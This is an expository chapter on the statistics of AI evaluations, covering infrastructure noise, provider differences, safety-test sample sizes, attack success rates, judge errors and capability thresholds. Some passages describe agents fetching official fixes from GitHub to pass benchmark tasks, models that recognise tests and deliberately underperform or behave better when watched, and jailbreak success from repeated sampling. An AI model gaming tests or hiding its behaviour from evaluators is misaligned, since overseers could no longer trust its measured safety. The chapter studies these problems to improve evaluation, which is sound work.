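Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic had set both the guaranteed resources and the limit for each container at the benchmark's recommended level, whereas the leaderboard's host let containers exceed that level temporarily. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six configurations, from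 strict enforcement to no limit. The table shows the three that Anthropic reports in most detail.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times as specified | 2.1% | About 2 points, within noise |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points |

Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevents crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that gain would need another explanation. Anthropic attributes it to agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing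 large packages or running heavy test suites.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install the standard Python packages for data science, which works with generous memory but crashes the container under a tight limit before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit. The memory limit can therefore change how two models rank as well as their scores, although Anthropic's experiment measured only the change in scores. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied, and Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

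The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points, measured over ten attempts at each of 227 problems. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the hard limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Until evaluators document and match their set-ups, it advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points. That threshold suits a benchmark like Terminal-Bench better than SWE-bench, where the measured effect was about half the threshold.

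Missing software can affect scores as much as missing memory. Buchanan and colleagues describe how Z.ai repaired the containers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 so that Claude Code could run properly. One repair installed a standard utility whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reports that the container repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Anyone comparing Claude Code with another scaffold before the repairs could have mistaken those 5.5 points for a difference in quality between the scaffolds.

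Internet access is another part of the environment. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

Sometimes part of a benchmark won't run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

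### Access to the model

Several companies may offer nominally the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and found differences between providers for every model it tested. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, even when these were shorter than the requested limit. Some also set token limits that were too low. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on this benchmark, which several providers don't allow.

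Requests can also lose their settings before they reach the provider. Requests for gpt-oss-120b that went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, reached Amazon Bedrock without the correct reasoning setting. The model then performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort. This fault is harder to notice than a rejected request because every answer is complete and looks normal.

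Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is common with new releases and that the bugs get fixed over time. This is a problem for independent evaluators, because readers most want a model's scores in the first few days after its release.

The interface can affect a model's score even when the developer hosts the model. Most providers accept requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which makes it easy to test many models with the same code, but some support only part of their features through it. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses interface instead. On tau-bench, where agents talk to a simulated user, MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and Chat Completions, which is larger than most scaffold effects. An evaluator who used Chat Completions for every model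 to keep the comparison fair would have introduced this difference.

### Counting errors

An evaluator who receives an error instead of an answer can count it as a failure, leave it out or try again. Suppose a model would correctly answer 90% of 150 easier questions and 50% of 50 hard ones, or 80% of all 200. Suppose also that a fault affects 20 of the questions.

| Fault | Score if errors count as failures | Score if errors are left out |
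|---|---|---|
| Rejected requests, spread evenly over all questions | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Cut-off answers, all on hard questions | 75.0% | 83.3% |

Leaving errors out gives the right score only if they are unrelated to how hard the question is. Rejected requests may well be unrelated, but cut-off answers usually aren't, because models tend to write more on hard questions. Dropping cut-off answers therefore usually makes the model look better than it is.

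Retrying is the best remedy for temporary faults. If each request has an independent 20% chance of failing, only 0.16% of questions remain unanswered after three retries. Retries help less when a provider is overloaded, because failures then cluster, and a fixed output limit will cut off long answers on every attempt.

In its provider experiment, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining errors as failures. For the scores on its public benchmarking hub, it makes sure that no errors remain, except in pathological cases. The first policy suits a company choosing a provider, because failed requests would affect its own users. The second suits someone comparing models, because a model shouldn't score lower just because its provider was busy.

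For agents, the evaluator also has to decide which failures count towards the score. Liu and Han scored attempts that hit a time, step or output limit like any others, but excluded attempts lost to infrastructure faults. Buchanan and colleagues took a similar approach when they analysed why agents failed on Terminal-Bench, excluding about 27% of all attempts because of such faults. With so many attempts missing, the remaining results are representative only if faults were no more common on hard tasks or for slow agents, which is a strong assumption.

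### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have changed it to reduce several of these problems. Version 2.1 raised limits that were too tight, so that the reference solution and the tests have at least 1.5 times the resources they need. This guarantees that a task is possible, but an agent may need more resources than the reference solution does, because it has to find the solution first.

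Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore sets resources by observing agents. Following Anthropic's method, the maintainers ran the tasks with ample headroom and then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation of each family solved them in all five attempts. The other six prompted refusals, had public solutions, or had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

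Errors are rarer than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining ones are refusals and responses that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble with that limit. Its leaderboard run used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and the maintainers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer outputs. The model's score may therefore still partly reflect that configuration choice.

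The long time limit makes the benchmark a better test of what agents can solve, but a worse measure of their speed. An agent that needs seven hours gets the same credit as one that needs ten minutes, so readers who care about speed or cost have to look at those figures separately.

Because the tasks and resources changed, scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't comparable. The maintainers have adopted a numbering system so that evaluators know what to do with old results.

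| Part of the version number that changes | What the maintainers changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | Tasks, prompts, tools or resources | Run the agents again |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The tests or judge that score the work | Score the saved work again |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation and other details that don't affect scores | Keep the scores |

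This distinction saves a great deal of money because rescoring saved work is far cheaper than repeating hours of agent work, but only if evaluators keep the files their agents produced. The version number covers only the benchmark, while the scaffolds keep changing. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular scaffolds release more than two updates a day. For one scaffold tested with a fixed model, 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain in score but nearly doubled token use.

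## Safety evaluations: rare failures, thresholds and changing conditions

Most capability benchmarks use tasks that models fail fairly often, but safety evaluators often look for behaviour that may appear only once in hundreds or thousands of responses. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model. An evaluator may want to compare two models' harm rates, estimate an upper bound on one model's harm rate, or determine whether a dangerous capability has crossed a threshold. A set of prompts can be large enough for one of these purposes and far too small for another.

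### Comparing two harm rates

Suppose a developer believes that a new model produces harmful outputs half as often as the old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many prompts it takes to detect such an improvement. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.995)}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}679$$

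prompts per model. A one-sided test looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which can also detect that the new model is worse, needs 4,670.

The comparison needs so many prompts because the information comes from the failures, which are rare. On 3,679 prompts, the two models would average about 37 and 18 harmful outputs. On 520 prompts, they would average 5.2 and 2.6, and the safer model would have at least as many failures as the other about 22% of the time. If both harm rates were one-tenth as high, the comparison would need about 37,000 prompts per model.

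Kaur applied the same assumptions to eight widely used safety suites. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100, so none came near 80%. AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular sets of harmful requests, had 22.6% and 18.7%. With a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

These percentages depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, so they don't show which suite is best. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

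The calculation also treats the two models' results as unrelated. Pairing the results by prompt reduces the number of prompts needed if the models fail on the same ones. In the best case, the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails, and about 1,340 shared prompts would be enough. Seven of the eight suites contain fewer than that.

### An upper limit after no failures

Safety tests often find no failures at all. If a model's true harm rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

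$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.57%, or one in 174, and no failures in 2,100 gives one in 701. If there is one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the bound for 520 prompts rises to 0.9%.

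A model with a serious problem can easily pass a small test. The table shows Kaur's figures for the probability of seeing no failures.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
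| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Ruling out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses, while detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes thousands of prompts. Existing test suites are therefore much better at bounding the rates of common harms than at comparing models. Even a very large benchmark will probably miss a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

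### How convincing a clean result is

Kaur also expresses the evidence as a change in odds. Suppose an evaluator initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (0.99/0.995)^520 = 0.073, so they fall about 14-fold. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

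How far the odds must fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a 100-fold drop. This takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

A model with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 prompts without a failure, so a rule that allowed no failures would reject nearly all such models. To accept them reliably, an evaluator has to allow some failures and use more prompts.

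Kaur reports that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harmful output. Both results favour a rate below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would average 5.2 harmful outputs on 520 prompts. If other testers can reproduce the single harmful output, it also establishes that the model can produce that output, whereas no number of clean results could establish that it can't.

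### Prompts that fail together

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many safety prompts share a template, so the design effect described earlier applies. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound after a test with no failures rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that substituting the smaller number is only an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering directly.

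Repeated responses to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses. If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five responses was flagged, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. That share is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it.

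### Why test prompts don't give a deployment rate

Authors of safety benchmarks choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble. The failure rate on those prompts is therefore not the rate among ordinary users. To get from one to the other, an evaluator needs to know how common each kind of request is:

$$\text{deployment rate} = \sum_c (\text{share of requests of kind } c) \times (\text{failure rate on kind } c).$$

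Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests of one kind, and one request in 10,000 is of that kind. The model then produces one such failure per million requests. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, that would be about ten failures a day.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of weighting. It combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a benchmark with each topic's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hateful ones, a ratio of about two. After weighting, the estimated rates were about 1 and 7 per 100,000 requests. The paper's figures for violence and sexual content match its formula only if the two topics' frequencies are swapped, so they are omitted here.

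The weighting assumes that the benchmark's prompts on a topic are as hard to handle safely as real requests on that topic, which is doubtful for prompts written to be difficult. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Because that comparison covers only ordinary use, the benchmarks might still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

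A failure rate also leaves out how bad each failure is. Two models can both fail 1% of the time, one with rude remarks and the other with dangerous instructions. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity.

### What an attack success rate counts

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave and often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they obtained a harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

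The number of attempts has the most obvious effect on an attack's measured success rate. In one comparison that the researchers examined, an attack with a success rate of 89% seemed far better than another with 31%. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and scoring the most promising one, whereas the 31% came from a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%.

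Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 unmodified requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model. A judge rated at least one response harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported an 88% success rate for its most successful attack on the same model. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges. But much of the attack's apparent success could have come from trying many times.

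As with pass@*k*, the failure rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. If each harmful request is tried 50 times, a model that always complies with the same 20% of requests still fails on 20% of them, while a model with an independent 20% chance of complying on each attempt fails on practically 100%.

Other choices also change the result. In a hypothetical example, two models receive the same 200 harmful requests, and an expert sorts their first responses.

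| First response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 150 | 176 |
| Some cooperation, but nothing usable | 30 | 4 |
| Usable harmful detail | 8 | 12 |
| No output because of an error | 12 | 8 |

Over ten attempts, model A gives usable harmful detail at least once for 40 of the requests and model B for 14, because B keeps failing on the same requests. Six reasonable-looking rules give these attack success rates.

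| What counts as a success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable harmful detail | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| The same, leaving out errors | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Any cooperation | 19.0% | 8.0% |
| Anything except a clear refusal | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| Usable detail, according to a judge that also flags half of the unusable answers | 11.5% | 7.0% |
| Usable detail at least once in ten attempts | 20.0% | 7.0% |

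Model A looks safer under the top two rules and less safe under the other four. The 2-point gap in the top row is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't show which model is safer. "Anything except a clear refusal" is the worst of these rules, because it counts a broken connection as a successful attack. Whether to use one attempt or ten depends on whether the threat is a casual user or someone who keeps trying. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts before testing.

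A low attack success rate isn't enough to show that a model is good, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Evaluators therefore also need to report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Judge errors when harm is rare

If a judge correctly flags a share *t* of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha),$$

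where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false accusations against one model and misses more harm from the other. This can happen in practice. They cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, an error that was rare with other models.

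False positives distort measured harm rates most when real harm is rare. Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, the measured rate is 1.09%. If a new version halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to 1.05%, a change too small to detect easily with any feasible number of prompts. Having people check every flagged output would remove most of this error and take little work, because few outputs are flagged.

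The requests may also be less harmful than their label suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a question about using dating apps successfully. They considered only one of the ten prompts in the set's political category a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many of those successes were probably helpful answers to legitimate questions.

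### Weak elicitation

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through good prompts, tools, enough time and repeated attempts. If elicitation is weak, the model scores below its ability. A refusal counts as a good result in a test of harmful behaviour, but in a capability test it leaves a gap in the data because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

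In Kaur's framework, a negative result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. Here $q_1$ is the chance that the procedure finds the capability in a model that has it, and $q_0$ is the chance that it reports the capability in a model that doesn't. The table starts from even odds. The top and bottom rows use Kaur's illustrative rates, and the middle row adds a weak procedure.

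| Chance of finding the capability when it exists | Chance of a false report | Probability that the model has it after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 44% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |

The procedure in the bottom row gives a positive result almost regardless of whether the capability exists, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. In this calculation, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed.

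Evaluators can estimate $q_1$ by running the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The estimate will be too high if the new model, unlike the reference model, recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend capability thresholds that are convenient to measure, correspond to a specific threat, and are clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed them. They want evaluators to settle disagreements about the threshold while designing the test, before seeing the score. They also recommend tasks with difficulty levels at and around the threshold, so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching it.

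Safety thresholds need a margin for both sampling error and weak elicitation. Suppose a developer decides that a model that can solve 60% of a certain kind of task needs stronger safeguards, and tests it on 100 such tasks. A model whose true rate is exactly 60% will score below 52% about 5% of the time, so to miss no more than 5% of such models, the developer must act on any score of 52% or more. With 400 tasks, the developer could raise this cutoff to 56%.

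If better tools and prompts could plausibly add another 15 points, the trigger for the 100-task test falls to 37%. Adding tasks can narrow the margin for sampling error but not the margin for better tools and prompts. A lower trigger also flags more models that are below the threshold, which delays their release or restricts them needlessly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful it would be to flag a model below the threshold compared with missing one above it, which can't be determined statistically.

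Weak elicitation makes low scores hard to interpret, and saturation does the same to high scores. If a model solves nearly every task, its ability might be just above the hardest task or far beyond it. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, this result couldn't show whether the model had crossed it.

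### When developers run out of tests

A company whose tests have saturated still has to decide whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Most of the tests of autonomous work were saturated, and the judgement about the model's capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Colleagues at one company share experiences and incentives, so their answers are not independent. Nobody knows how often such a survey would miss a model that had crossed the threshold.

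*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by the summer of 2026, and that the company still rated the risk "low" but with less conviction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updated the threshold for automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but revising it as models approach it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

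METR had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning threshold should lie well below the level at which disaster becomes likely. But the threshold gives little warning if informed reviewers can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

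METR also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In the terms used above, they doubted that $q_1$ was high, so the reassuring results changed their view only a little. Their review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the argument without testing the models again.

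### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, test results can't give a reliable estimate of its harm rate. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations and warns that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Researchers have tried to measure test awareness using a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. They average the activations separately for prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. The model's score is how well that direction separates a new set of test and deployment prompts.

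The method has no set way to announce a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of suggesting a test and six ways of suggesting real use, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Depending on the wording, larger models could look more or less aware of tests than smaller ones. Changing only the deployment wording moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 pairs of wordings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the direction of this trend, and both results fall within the range that Noël produced.

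A correlation based on four models can easily arise by chance, but the trend for a given wording was stable. When Noël split the scoring prompts into two halves, the trends in the halves agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.87 after adjustment for length. But different wordings produced model rankings that hardly agreed, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.07, not significantly different from no agreement.

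Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and item, so adding items barely improves reliability. With one wording, an unlimited number of items would raise it only from 0.018 to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional threshold of 0.8.

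These figures describe how well the method separates four small, related models, which may not differ much in their awareness of tests. A more varied group would probably give higher reliability, as it did for language-model judges. The evidence that the wording can reverse a published trend is stronger, because Noël found trends in both directions again in two other model families.

Noël also tried 12 ways of carrying out the calculation that all fitted the published description, differing in details such as which layers of the model to include. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

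The score may not reflect awareness of tests. In the standard scoring set, the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so a probe can separate them by appearance. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by partly separating a prompt's purpose from its format. Probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and became unreliable on free-form prompts.

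Neither study shows that models can't recognise tests. A model might recognise a test by its layout, as a student recognises an exam by its answer boxes. But a probe that detects the layout doesn't show that the model has concluded it is being tested or will act on that conclusion. Evidence for that would have to include a change in the model's behaviour.

### When variation is noise and when it is the finding

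Whether a difference between conditions is noise depends on the claim being tested. Evaluators comparing how aware two models are of tests should average over many test announcements, because the effect of any particular one is noise. But if the claim is that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, they should not average over test-like and realistic prompts, because that would hide the difference they are trying to measure.

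An evaluator can separate the two by using several wordings for each condition. In this invented example, an evaluator measures how often two models take a harmful action under three wordings that suggest a test and three that suggest real use. Each percentage comes from so many responses that its sampling error is negligible.

| | Wordings that suggest a test | Wordings that suggest real use | Difference between averages | Standard error |
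|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2%, 3%, 4% | 8%, 10%, 12% | 7 points | 1.3 points |
| Model B | 1%, 4%, 10% | 3%, 6%, 15% | 3 points | 4.5 points |

The standard error comes from the spread among wordings within each condition. Model A does more harm under every realistic wording than under any test-like one, which is good evidence that it responds to the condition. Model B's difference is smaller than the ordinary effect of rewording, so it isn't evidence that B recognises tests. More responses to the same six prompts wouldn't change that, but more prompts could.

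An evaluator with only one wording per condition can't make this distinction. If the chosen wordings happened to give 1% and 15%, model B would appear to hide its behaviour during tests. If they gave 10% and 3%, it would appear to behave worse when tested.

Model B's 15% may still matter if users could plausibly send that prompt, because the model does harm about one in seven times it receives it, whether or not it classifies the prompt as a test. Averaging all six wordings gives 6.5%, which is a reasonable summary only if users send them about equally often. If an attacker can choose the wording, the highest rate is the relevant one. In a real test with fewer responses, the evaluator should confirm that rate on new responses, as with any score picked for being the highest.

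## Designing and reporting a trustworthy comparison

Tasks, runs, prompts, judges and scaffolds can all add error to a comparison. The standard error that evaluators usually publish covers only the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. How much the other sources matter depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### One gap, several sources of error

In an invented example, two models each attempt the same 500 tasks once, as agents in the same scaffold. Model A solves 58 tasks that model B fails, and B solves 43 that A fails. Their results differ on about 20% of the tasks, and A leads by 3 percentage points. The paired standard error is √(0.20/500), or 2.0 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points.

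Suppose switching scaffolds also shifts each model's true score, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, independently for the two models. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points across scaffolds. For a claim about the models in scaffolds of this kind, the standard error is √(2.0² + 2.1²) = 2.9 points, and the interval runs from −2.7 to 8.7.

To compare ways of spending money, suppose that half of the variance from tasks and runs comes from luck in single attempts, and the other half comes from tasks that suit one model better than the other. The table gives variances in squared points.

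| Design | Attempts per model | Tasks | Luck | Scaffolds | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run, one scaffold | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 500 tasks, four runs, one scaffold | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 tasks, one run, one scaffold | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 500 tasks, one run in each of four scaffolds | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
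| 500 tasks, a quarter of them in each of four scaffolds | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 tasks, a quarter of them in each of four scaffolds | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Dividing the original 500 tasks among four scaffolds takes no extra attempts, yet it reduces the error about as much as adding 1,500 new tasks. The extra work is in getting four scaffolds to run on the benchmark.

Detecting a true 3-point gap with 80% power in one particular scaffold would take about 1,750 tasks. Detecting the same gap across scaffolds in general would take about 3,400 tasks with eight scaffolds, and no number of tasks would be enough with only one.

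An evaluator who has used only one scaffold can't estimate the 1.5-point figure. Four scaffolds give a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the observed one. Using the figure from a larger study of similar models is often better.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) estimated these components for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of the leaderboard's model rankings would rise by at most 0.10 if the scaffolds stayed the same. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The individual figures are very uncertain because each benchmark has just two or three scaffolds. Still, it is plausible that more tasks would help little wherever different scaffolds favour different models.

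The same problem arises with judges when language models score an evaluation. Anand found that resampling only the items gave intervals that were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because it ignored differences between judges. Anand's best designs for a fixed number of judge calls always used a single run.

Repeated runs reduce error more on some tests than on others with the same average score. NIST compares two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about formal logic, results varied more between attempts at the same question, so extra runs would remove more of the error.

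### What to fix, average or report separately

A company that will deploy either model in one particular scaffold should test both in that scaffold. The other scaffolds are irrelevant to its decision, so it can leave the 2.1 points out of its error budget. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. The same data can therefore be enough to tell which combination did better but not which model is better.

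Averaging suits choices that the evaluator could have made differently without changing the claim, such as equivalent wordings of an instruction. The average still depends on how the conditions are weighted. If model A leads by 4 points in a scaffold that 90% of customers use and trails by 6 in one that 10% use, it trails by 1 point in a simple average but leads by 3 in an average weighted by usage.

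It is better to report results separately for some conditions, either because readers need to choose between them or because the difference between them is the finding. Examples are reasoning mode on or off, a short or long time limit, and prompts that do or don't suggest to the model that it is being tested. Separate results are also better when the models' ranking reverses between conditions, because the average gap could be near zero even though the gap in each condition is substantial.

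None of this applies to a faulty procedure. If one answer extractor rejects correct answers, averaging its score with that of a working extractor leaves half the error in the result. The evaluator should repair the extractor and rescore every model.

Estimates of how much templates matter also have to account for chance. If ten templates all had a true accuracy of 50% and the evaluator collected 100 answers with each, their observed accuracies would still have a standard deviation of about 5 points. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of Beta distributions to the success rates to estimate their true spread from a few trials each. In one test on repeated tasks, estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80. An evaluator can apply the method to templates by treating each one as a task.

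### Crossed designs

A crossed design tests every model under every condition. Without crossing, the effect of a condition can be mistaken for a difference between models. Suppose any model scores 5 points higher in scaffold X than in scaffold Y. If model A scores 63% in X and model B scores 60% in Y, A appears to lead by 3 points, but B would lead by 2 if both ran in the same scaffold.

Public leaderboards often lack many of the possible combinations of model and scaffold. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the programming benchmark USACO has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of 24 did. These counts treat one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. A statistical model can partly separate the effects of model and scaffold by using those that also appear on other benchmarks. The researchers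 acknowledge that it can also produce an estimate when the data contain no such link, but that estimate then rests on assumptions instead of evidence.

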